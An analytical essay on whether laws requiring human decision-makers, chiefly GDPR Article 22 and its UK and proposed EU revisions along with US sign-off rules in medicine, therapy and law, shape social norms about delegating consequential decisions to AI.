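# How laws that reserve decisions for humans shape social norms about delegating to AI

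## What it means for a law to change a norm by what it says

Some laws require a person rather than a machine to make certain decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to some decisions that software makes alone. Many legal systems also require a licensed doctor or engineer to approve particular kinds of work. Here, a human-decision rule means any legal rule that requires a person to make or approve a given decision. Such rules matter more as companies and public bodies hand more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). Lawyers usually ask whether people obey these rules and whether regulators enforce them. The rules may also change what people consider acceptable, including people whom no regulator will ever check. Such a change would be an expressive effect, which is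 a change in beliefs, norms or conduct that comes from what a law says, apart from its penalties.

### Penalty and declaration

Suppose a manager lets software rank her team by output, pick the person at the bottom and send the dismissal notice. The manager hears about it afterwards. The legislature then passes a law under which only a human may dismiss an employee.

The dominant view among lawyers and laypeople is that such a law works through incentives, as Janice Nadler notes in *Expressive law and social norms* (2024). On this view, people refrain from an unlawful act when the expected punishment, which depends on its severity and likelihood, outweighs the benefit. If delegation saves the firm *b* per dismissal, the fine is *F* and the chance of detection is *p*, the manager will keep delegating as long as *b* > *pF*. For example, if the saving is €400, the fine is €10,000 and the chance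 of detection is one in a hundred, the expected fine is €100, so delegation still pays. The regulator would have to catch more than four cases in a hundred to make delegation unprofitable. Below that rate, on the incentive account, the law will change nothing.

If the manager stops anyway, she has some other reason. She may have read about the new law and concluded that people now look down on letting a program fire someone, and that other managers in her trade have stopped doing it, which would be an expressive effect of the law.

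In practice, a law's expressive effect is hard to separate from the effect of its sanctions, because punishment is only one form of legal coercion. Nadler, following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, gives the example of a will: someone who draws it up in the wrong form pays no fine, but the will is invalid. Similarly, a legislature could make machine-issued dismissals void without fining anyone. A manager who then starts writing the dismissal letters herself is responding to a sanction, even though nobody has punished her. Anyone who wants to demonstrate an expressive effect has to rule out this kind of response as well as responses to punishment.

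### What counts as a norm

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe (a) that most people in their reference network follow it (an empirical expectation), and (b) that most people in that network think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). The reference network consists of the people whose conduct and opinions matter for the choice at hand. For the manager, that probably means other managers and the personnel department, so a law could change public opinion considerably without affecting her.

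The most important words in this definition are "on condition that". Four managers might all refuse to let software dismiss anyone, but for different reasons. Anna thinks the software makes too many mistakes. Ben refuses because he believes other managers do. Carla refuses because she believes that other managers do and that they think she should too. David thinks machine dismissal is wrong whatever anybody else does or believes. In Bicchieri's terms, Anna follows a custom, Ben a descriptive norm, Carla a social norm and David a moral rule. The managers behave alike, but they would respond differently to new circumstances. Better software would change Anna's practice. News that every rival had automated its dismissals would change Ben's, and Carla's too, since her preference depends on both beliefs. Neither development would change David's. A law that alters beliefs about other people would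 most obviously affect Ben and Carla.

Personal attitudes, perceived norms and conduct therefore need to be measured separately. A personal attitude is what someone approves of, whatever others think. A perceived norm is what she believes others do and approve of. Conduct is what she does. Bicchieri reports that general attitudes correlate only weakly with behaviour, if at all, although an attitude to a specific act can predict that act better. In a UNICEF study she cites, many caregivers who disapproved of physically punishing children still did it, with a median of 50 percent across countries. One possible explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group privately dislike a practice but wrongly infer from one another's behaviour that the others support it.

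Every manager in an office might dislike letting software handle dismissals, yet go along with it because the others seem comfortable. A law could end this by correcting what the managers believe about one another, without changing anyone's private opinion. Because people may go along with a practice they dislike, a poll showing public disapproval of AI dismissals is weak evidence about what managers do.

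Bicchieri also separates norms from conventions, such as driving on one side of the road. Once a convention exists, everybody does better by keeping to it. People are usually tempted to break norms, which last only if others reward compliance or punish breaches. Managers would be tempted to break a norm against letting machines fire people, since doing so would save them time and an unpleasant conversation.

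### The causal claim and the moral claim

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 1996 article *On the Expressive Function of Law* was an influential account of the expressive effects of law. Matthew Adler's *Expressive theories of law: a skeptical overview* (2000) summarizes its argument that a law's meaning can have significant effects, above all on social norms, and that officials must therefore consider the statements they make by legislating. According to Adler, Sunstein had earlier suggested that a society might insist on an anti-discrimination law for expressive reasons even without knowing whether it helped minorities, but he had moved away from this position by 1996. Some critics of emissions trading objected that it treats nature as an ordinary good with a price, but Sunstein did not think this was a good objection if trading saved billions of dollars for the same environmental protection.

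Sunstein drew back from the moral claim that laws are right or wrong for what they express. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes defend it at length in *Expressive Theories of Law: A General Restatement* (2000). On their account, a person suffers an expressive harm when others treat her according to a principle that expresses an inappropriate attitude towards her. When neighbours toss beer bottles onto your lawn, their disregard for you is a harm beyond the litter, and one you would not suffer if the wind had blown the bottles there. Anderson and Pildes apply this to states too, and hold that state action expressing an impermissible attitude is wrong whatever its cultural or material consequences. One could argue similarly that a firm that leaves a dismissal to software treats the worker as not worth anybody's attention, and that this wrongs her even if the program chose accurately and the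 severance pay was generous.

Adler argued against expressive theories of law on the ground that the linguistic meaning of an official act has no fundamental bearing on whether the act is morally right. Anderson and Pildes replied in the same law review volume that expressing an attitude is different from communicating it. For example, a shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, though she doesn't want anyone to know about it. In a rejoinder, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler accepted that the two sides had "failed to join issue". He listed four things that "expressive theory of law" might mean, including a theory about the cultural impact of legal decisions, and said that he had criticised only theories of linguistic meaning.

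So the exchange barely affects the causal claim that laws change norms. The two claims are also independent. Nadler notes that the people who fought over sodomy laws in the United States understood that those laws were unlikely to change sexual behaviour, and perhaps attitudes too; they fought because they saw the laws as a statement about their community. Someone could likewise support a ban on letting machines dismiss workers without expecting it to change how any manager thinks. Whether human-decision rules shape norms about delegation is a causal question, so answering it requires evidence about beliefs and behaviour.

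### Degrees of delegation

"Letting software dismiss a worker" covers at least three arrangements:

- **The machine advises.** The manager asks for a ranking or an assessment, then makes up her own mind.
- **The machine decides, subject to sign-off.** The software picks the worker and drafts the letter, and nothing goes out until the manager approves it.
- **The machine decides alone.** The notice goes out and the manager learns of it later, if at all.

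Data protection lawyers call a decision "solely automated" if it is made without meaningful human involvement. A rule against such decisions leaves room for software that decides subject to a person's sign-off, and the difficulty is then judging how meaningful the sign-off is.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define delegation as adopting an AI system's recommendation in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives or reduced thought. By this definition, asking the software for background is not necessarily delegation, and a manager who merely takes "advice" may be delegating almost everything. The paper adds that supervision can become quick approval if the person lacks the time, information or incentive to contest the output. It also acknowledges that evidence of delegation in this strong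 sense is uneven, because most studies record willingness or self-reported use.

The figures on dismissals have that weakness. In July 2026 the résumé site ResumeTemplates.com surveyed 1,000 American managers who already used AI at work, at companies with more than 500 employees. According to its report, *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026), 59 percent used AI to help decide on layoffs. Two in five had let it make a layoff decision with no human review, and 17 percent did so often or all the time. The trade publication HR Dive adds that 57 percent would never let AI make such decisions unsupervised, and that 91 percent would override a recommendation they disagreed with, though a manager can only override a recommendation she has read. A year earlier, Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) reported from another résumé company's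 poll that 20 percent of managers using AI for personnel decisions let it decide without human input. The two polls used different questions and samples, so they cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that all three arrangements already exist. Neither poll measures a norm, which would require asking managers what they think other managers do and what those managers would think of them.

### Why a norm might matter

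Laws and fines may not be enough without norms, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason. It warns that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, each sensible on its own. The paper argues that as AI systems make faster and better decisions, firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that cede control, and may eventually be unable to compete. A manager who insists on weighing each dismissal herself puts only her own firm at a disadvantage, while her rival goes from taking AI advice to signing off on AI decisions to full automation, and gains a little at each step. A norm that bound both managers would reduce the rival's advantage, and it could affect decisions that no inspector sees.

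Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight and cultural norms among the possible remedies, but they call such measures mostly stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and they think companies may delegate regardless of the spirit or the letter of the law.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this picture leaves society out. He reads such scenarios as including only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who see a change coming reinterpret it, organise and push back. A norm against delegation would be one form of that resistance. But he argues from social theory and historical analogy, and does not show that the resistance would be strong enough to offset a cost advantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives.

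### The argument in five premises

The claim that human-decision rules do useful work through norms needs all of the following to be true:

1. People who could delegate a decision know of the rule and read it as disapproval of delegation.
2. That reading shifts the perceived norm, meaning what they believe others do and approve of.
3. The shifted norm changes conduct beyond what enforcement achieves.
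4. What changes is who judges the case, and not only who signs the form.
5. The norm is worth having, and it survives as AI gets cheaper and better.

If each premise has a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a one-in-three chance. The law could still partly succeed. If the first three premises hold and the fourth fails, the law has changed behaviour, but a manager now signs letters without reading them.

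A law may fail to change a norm by what it says because people don't know what it says. Nadler reports that most people have no independent knowledge of most criminal law and assume that it matches their existing moral intuitions. A manager who sees nothing wrong with letting software dismiss employees may therefore assume that it is legal and learn nothing from the statute. This is less likely at large employers, which have lawyers to correct them. People can also take the wrong lesson from a rule they do know. Bicchieri recalls Montaigne's complaint that French laws reserving velvet and gold lace for princes made everyone else want them. Similarly, a manager might conclude from a rule requiring a human decision that the software must be very good if someone had to forbid its use.

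Whether the norm would last may also depend on managers' confidence in the software. HR Dive reports that in the 2026 survey, 80 percent of the managers who were confident in AI's layoff decisions let it run unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 52 percent of those who were only somewhat confident. If confidence leads managers to delegate, better software will weaken the norm. But managers may also have become confident because they had already left the software unsupervised and saw nothing go wrong.

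## The European right not to be subject to solely automated decisions

The best-known rule reserving decisions for humans rather than computers grew out of a French scandal. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* exposed SAFARI, a government project to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identification number. The government responded to the outcry by appointing a commission on computing and civil liberties, and parliament passed a law on the subject in January 1978. Under Article 1, computing had to serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved judging a person's conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public offices and private firms could use such processing for these decisions, but not as the sole basis.

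The word "sole" therefore mattered a great deal to offices and firms. A bank clerk who looked at a computer profile and then at the applicant's payslip could claim to have complied with the law, even if the payslip had little or no effect on the decision.

### What the drafters feared

The European Union extended the French idea to all its members through Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required them to pass their own laws giving every person a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects on a person or significantly affected them, and that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

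The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, in *Minding the Machine* (2001), found two reasons for the rule in the European Commission's explanations of its drafts. In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. If an institution judges someone only by his "data shadow", he has no chance to influence the outcome. In 1992 the Commission added the worry that human decision-makers may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, because it looks objective, and abdicate their own responsibility.

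The rule is a poor fit for the Commission's 1992 worry. Suppose software ranks a team, and the manager dismisses the person at the bottom because the ranking looks scientific. She has done what the Commission feared, but because she took part in the decision, a rule about *solely* automated decisions may not cover it.

Meg Leta Jones, in *The right to a human in the loop* (2017), places these reasons in a longer political history. European lawmakers treated automated judgement as a threat to human dignity, and data protection law came to include a right to have a person involved. American lawmakers tended to promote automation because they saw computers as fair and objective. Her account makes it harder to attribute European attitudes to the law. If a survey found that Germans disapprove of machine-issued dismissals more than Americans do, the law might have caused the difference, or earlier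 disapproval might have led to the law.

Bygrave noted that Article 15 required states to create a right but did not itself ban automated decisions, so a firm could go on making them about anyone who never exercised that right. He compared the provision to a house of cards because it applied only if several conditions held at once. Member states also wrote it into national law in different ways. German law banned basing such decisions exclusively on automated processing. Under the British Data Protection Act 1998, a person who wanted a human decision had to send the organisation a written notice.

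### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 in May 2018. Unlike a directive, the GDPR binds firms and public bodies directly. Three conditions must hold before Article 22 applies:

1. Somebody's personal data lead to a decision about that person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. Profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, counts as such processing.
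3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects him or her in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions this right covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. An automated dismissal would also be covered because it ends a contract, but an automated choice of which shoes to advertise usually would not be.

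Even when all three conditions hold, the organisation may automate the decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if it is authorised by a law that also protects the person's rights, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Separate articles require the organisation to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

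An employer who lets software dismiss people would struggle to rely on any of these exceptions. Workers can rarely refuse their employer freely, so their consent is rarely valid. Few laws authorise dismissals by software. The firm could argue that automation was necessary to perform the employment contract, but that is hard to show when a manager could have made the decision. Most of the unreviewed layoff decisions that American managers reported in the 2026 survey would probably have been unlawful in the EU.

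The word "solely" leaves a gap for decisions that a human signs off. Europe's data protection authorities tried to narrow it in guidelines they revised in 2018, which count a person's involvement only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Reviewers may not always meet this standard in practice, most obviously when their review is a token one.

### A right to invoke or a prohibition

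Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the "right not to be subject" to a decision in Article 22 is a right that people have to invoke or a prohibition. Suppose a bank's software rejects 10,000 loan applications a year, none of the exceptions applies, and one applicant in a hundred objects. If people have to invoke the right, the bank must give human decisions to 100 applicants, and the other 9,900 rejections stand. If Article 22 is a prohibition, all 10,000 rejections broke the law, whether or not anybody complained.

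The text favours the first reading. It uses the word "right" and sits in the chapter on individual rights, beside the right to object. The drafters used the word "prohibited" where they wanted a prohibition, as in the GDPR's article on sensitive data and the provision on automated decisions in the directive on police data, which the EU adopted at the same time. Luca Tosoni defended the first reading in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions* (2021).

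The data protection authorities took the other side in their guidelines. The best argument for their view is the article's structure. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide human intervention to anyone who asks. If the main rule gave people only a right to ask for a human decision, they would have much the same protection inside the exceptions as outside them, and the exceptions would seem to serve little purpose. A second, practical argument is that people cannot invoke the right if they don't know that it exists or that software made the decision.

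The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a debt and supplies the scores to banks. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court called OQ. OQ then asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions and it did not.

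The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, a person could be left without protection, because the bank could point to its human clerk and the agency could say it had only supplied a number. The applicant could not get an explanation from the bank either, because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

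SCHUFA partly addresses the concern the Commission raised in 1992, because involving a clerk who always follows the score no longer takes the whole process outside the rule. But the court did not specify how much a decision must depend on a score to draw "strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A bank whose clerks depart from the score in one case out of five would have a better defence, but it is unclear whether that defence would succeed.

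The ruling also left the wording of Article 22 different from its legal effect. The article is worded as a right, so a reader could reasonably conclude that a firm may automate decisions until somebody objects. Under the case law, the firm needs an exception before it starts. If the law influences norms through its text, managers would learn something different from the article than from the enforceable rule.

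### From dead letter to €825 million

Courts and regulators rarely applied the rule for most of its history. Isak Mendoza and Bygrave's *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017) found little litigation or enforcement under the 1995 version. Courts and regulators have used the rule somewhat more under the GDPR. Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022) gathered more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and pieces of official guidance from across Europe. That is a modest number for a continent where lenders, employers and benefits agencies automate decisions, and many of those cases ended without a finding that anyone had broken Article 22.

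Some of the clearest cases involve platform companies. The Italian data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly for the way its software managed riders. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought this review had been little more than symbolic.

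In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, summarised the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the EDPB, Uber has since stopped the violations, but it has appealed and no court has given a final judgment.

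The case started when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French authority passed the complaints to the Dutch one because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022, and the fine came about four years after it ended. In practice, the prohibition took effect because drivers noticed what had happened to them and an organisation helped them complain, even if a prohibition does not need anyone to invoke it.

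The fine against Uber makes it harder to tell whether Article 22 has an expressive effect. Before 2026, a manager could assume that the chance of a fine was close to nil and that any fine would be small. If she obeyed Article 22 anyway, fear of a fine was an unlikely explanation, although she might still have worried about a lawsuit or followed her lawyers' advice. A large company that adds human reviewers after August 2026 may be doing so only because the expected fine cancels the savings from automation. If automated deactivation saves a large platform €1 million a year, for example, a yearly chance of about one in 825 of a fine as large as Uber's is enough to cancel the benefit. Smaller firms have less to fear, because the GDPR caps fines for this kind of breach at €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

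The fine also publicized the rule. According to the EDPB summary, the Dutch authority found that Uber had violated "the prohibition of fully automated decision-making". That is blunter than Article 22, which never uses the word "prohibition" and has three exceptions. Trade press coverage reached people who seldom read data protection law. For example, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) introduced Article 22 to readers in the advertising business, under a picture caption about Uber's fine. A regulator can therefore change what people think the law is without changing the text. But because the penalty and the public condemnation came together, nobody can tell from the Uber case alone which of them influenced other firms.

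### Britain's new wording

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then amended its own version. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced Article 22. A British organisation may now leave most of its significant decisions to software without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions. It needs a lawful ground for using the data, as it would for any other processing. It must also tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

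The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. For instance, an organisation still needs explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest to let software alone make a significant decision using health records. Organisations also cannot automate a significant decision on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground for processing that the same Act created.

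The British statute is stricter than the European one in one respect, because it defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. In the EU, that standard comes from guidance and case law. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and the government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A British firm can no longer argue from the statute that any human involvement is enough to stop a decision being solely automated. It also has less reason to argue this, since a firm that admits software made the decision usually just has to provide the safeguards.

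Article 22 required an employer without an exception to put a person in charge before dismissing a worker. Under the British articles, data protection law now allows software to dismiss the worker first, and a person becomes involved if the worker asks. Ordinary employment law still applies in both places.

Other governments regulate automated decisions differently. From January 2027, California will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to notify people beforehand and, in many cases, to let them opt out. From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave wholly or largely to computer programs.

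### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data and privacy laws. It would have rewritten the opening of Article 22 to remove the reference to a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Under the proposed wording, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the same three cases as before: contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

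The Commission also added a clause to the contract exception, under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if someone could have made it by other means. Given enough time, a person can make almost any decision that software makes, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the exception would almost never apply. In their 2018 guidelines, the authorities had told organisations to ask whether a less intrusive and equally effective method existed, but accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software for a first sift.

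In a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to rewriting the right as a list of permitted cases.

Member states negotiate in the Council of the EU, where a rotating presidency drafts the compromises. The presidency first seemed inclined to leave Article 22 alone. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the article's structure appeared to have been dropped, and welcomed this. In April the presidency brought back a milder amendment. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes the new text as preserving both the prohibition and "the rights-based nature of the current GDPR provision". The three exceptions would stay the same, and the presidency moved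 the point about contracts to recital 38, in the preamble.

In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, the first paragraph of the provision again gives the data subject a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and now states the exceptions in the same sentence. The draft keeps the safeguards of human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision. Under Recital 38, a firm relying on a contract need not show that only software could have made the decision, but a firm choosing among equally effective automated systems should use the least intrusive one.

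A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A company could therefore cite recital 38 in its defence, but a court could still find that the automated decision was not "necessary" under Article 22. The Commission's version would have given the company a firmer defence.

In June the presidency left this part of the draft unchanged, according to its note to delegations, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026). In the note, the presidency responds to governments that wanted more simplification with a long list of what the text would do for businesses. The list includes cookies, data breaches and scientific research but not automated decisions, so the presidency evidently did not think it was offering companies much on that point.

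On 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate, document ST-14756-2026. The mandate most likely keeps the June solution, with the right in the article and the looser reading of "necessary" in the recital. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) covers the mandate's GDPR changes and mentions none to Article 22. An earlier attempt at agreement had failed on 7 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the last round of bargaining mostly concerned trade secrets, and that the amendment to the GDPR part called for a report on the burden on small companies. Still, the presidency revised the package between June and October, and the absence of a reported change is weaker evidence than the text of Article 22 in the mandate.

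Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to Rijo. The 2018 wording of Article 22 stays in force until the negotiators reach a deal.

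### What the wording changes

The table compares the versions. The first row is the baseline for the other three.

| Version | How the rule starts | Change of legal effect | Change of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in force since 2018 | A person has a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | Baseline: unlawful unless a contract, a law or explicit consent covers it | Baseline: the person has a claim against the machine's decision |
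| Commission proposal, November 2025 | A decision may be solely automated only in listed cases | The contract exception clearly applies even where a human could decide | The firm has a permission, with limits |
| Council drafts, April to June 2026 | A person has a right, unless an exception applies | A recital supports the wider contract exception | Very little |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, since February 2026 | A firm must provide safeguards for solely automated decisions | Most such decisions become lawful, with safeguards | Automation is normal, and people can challenge the result |

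Apart from the contract clause, the rules in the first two rows permit exactly the same decisions. After the SCHUFA ruling, a solely automated decision is unlawful unless an exception covers it, and under the Commission's wording it would be lawful only where one of the same exceptions applies. A firm that complied with one rule would therefore comply with the other. The Commission's version no longer begins with a person who has a right, and its main verb changes from "shall have" to "may".

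Some people would think this trivial. A lawyer advising a company would give the same advice either way, and few managers will ever read either sentence. But the rewording would also remove some legal insurance. The Court of Justice arrived at its prohibition by interpreting a text about a right, and a future court would have to interpret a text about permissions. It might be more generous to firms in doubtful cases, such as a bank whose clerks sometimes overrule the score. (The change could also cut the other way. "Only where" is a clearer way to write a prohibition than "the right not to be subject" ever was.)

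Others would object to the new wording even if it changed no court decision. Someone who shares Anderson and Pildes's view of expressive harm could hold that a legislature should address the worker as a person with a claim, and that it slights her by treating her as a condition on someone else's permission. A separate argument is that the new wording would make managers more comfortable with delegation.

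None of the actual reforms would test that claim cleanly. Britain changed the law's effect and its message on the same day, so if British employers now automate more decisions than Irish ones, the simplest explanation is that the law lets them. The Commission's proposal comes closer to changing only the message, but the contract clause would also give firms a new legal defence. The Council's drafts make a small legal change and barely change the message, so they could serve at best as a comparison.

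A survey experiment could test whether the wording of Article 22 itself affects norms. Researchers could show one group of managers the present wording and another group the "may ... only where" wording, with the same three exceptions and no contract clause, and tell both groups that the penalties are identical. They would then ask how many other managers leave dismissals to software, and what those managers would think of a colleague who did. If the second group gave higher estimates and expected less disapproval, the wording would have shifted the perceived norm without changing what the law allows. This result would still overstate the effect outside the laboratory, where managers are more likely to hear about Uber's fine than to read Article 22.

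## Sign-off rules in medicine, law, engineering, employment and war

Article 22 requires human involvement in some decisions but lets the organisation choose the human. A bank can let any employee with the authority and competence to change its loan refusals review them, and the applicant may never learn who the reviewer was. A sign-off rule instead reserves the decision for someone with a particular licence or office and makes that person answer for it. Doctors, lawyers and engineers worked under such rules long before AI, and legislators have recently rewritten some of the rules to account for it.

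### Refusing to pay for treatment

Since January 2025, a Californian health insurer cannot refuse a surgeon's request to pay for a patient's knee operation solely because its software finds the operation medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) provides that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and must first consider the surgeon's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances. The insurer must also give the surgeon the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible for the refusal, a duty that predates the act.

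The clinician is therefore accountable to a fellow doctor, who can phone to ask for an explanation. The state can impose administrative penalties on the insurer, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. The ban covers denials, delays and changes, so an insurer can probably still let software approve requests.

State Senator Josh Becker, SB 1120's main author, argued for the bill by saying that American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2 percent of them, or roughly 98,000, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). A right to human review on request would have helped few of the other patients. Treating Article 22 as a right that people must invoke has the same weakness. SB 1120 instead requires a clinician's decision before every refusal.

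Much of this was already law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120*, an analysis of the bill, cites existing provisions under which licensed clinicians decided such requests. Under one of them, "no individual" without the right licence may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer might have argued that a program is not an individual, and the new act removes that argument. If insurers now refuse fewer requests by machine, they may be responding to the act's message or only to the loss of that legal argument.

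In 2026, California added a rule, AB 1979, that requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when software informs a patient's care, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). A nurse who disagrees with a program's recommendation could cite this rule against her employer. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, so some people may see it as a defence of nurses' jobs.

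### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further in August 2025 with *Public Act 104-0054*, a law on AI in psychotherapy. A licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records as long as she keeps "full responsibility" for what it produces. AI may also draft a treatment plan, but only with her "review and approval", which is an ordinary sign-off rule. Other parts of the act are stricter. She may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and reading and signing the transcript afterwards does not make a chatbot session lawful.

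The act's stated purpose is to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers", including unregulated AI systems. It also bars unlicensed humans from offering therapy, though it exempts clergy, peer supporters and self-help materials. A reader could reasonably conclude that the legislature objected to unqualified therapists in general, with software as one example. The act does not restrict clients, so someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about her divorce breaks no rule, although she may hear of the law and wonder whether doing so is sensible.

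The law's supporters also argued that it would protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", according to a statement in the National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). People who notice that reason may take the safety argument less seriously.

Researchers would find it hard to show that the Illinois law changed anyone's opinion of AI therapy. Legislators passed it almost unanimously, partly in response to news stories about chatbots that gave harmful advice, as Mondaq's *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* explains. Many people in Illinois probably disapproved of AI therapy already. Researchers could compare Illinois with California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI and mental health professionals, on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*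 (2026). But Californians read the same news stories and also heard about the bill.

### The lawyer's signature

In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest American lawyers' association, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It allows lawyers to use AI for drafts and analysis, but they "may not abdicate their responsibilities" by relying solely on AI for tasks that need professional judgement. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The ABA cannot discipline anybody itself, because its opinions only interpret model rules, which states adopt in their own versions and enforce.

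Judges can punish lawyers for what they file. In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign each filing, and by submitting it certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. Many courts have imposed fines for such citations, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper.

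Chesterman (2022), in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, compares a lawyer who signs off on a program's advice to a law firm partner who approves an intern's memo. The comparison explains why the legal profession could adopt AI without inventing a new norm. Lawyers already knew that a partner who files work containing an intern's mistakes cannot blame the intern.

California has nevertheless written the norm into a statute. Under SB 574, a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI and must take reasonable steps to verify its output, according to the California Courts' *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026). Governor Newsom signed limits on AI in legal practice on 30 September 2026, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*.

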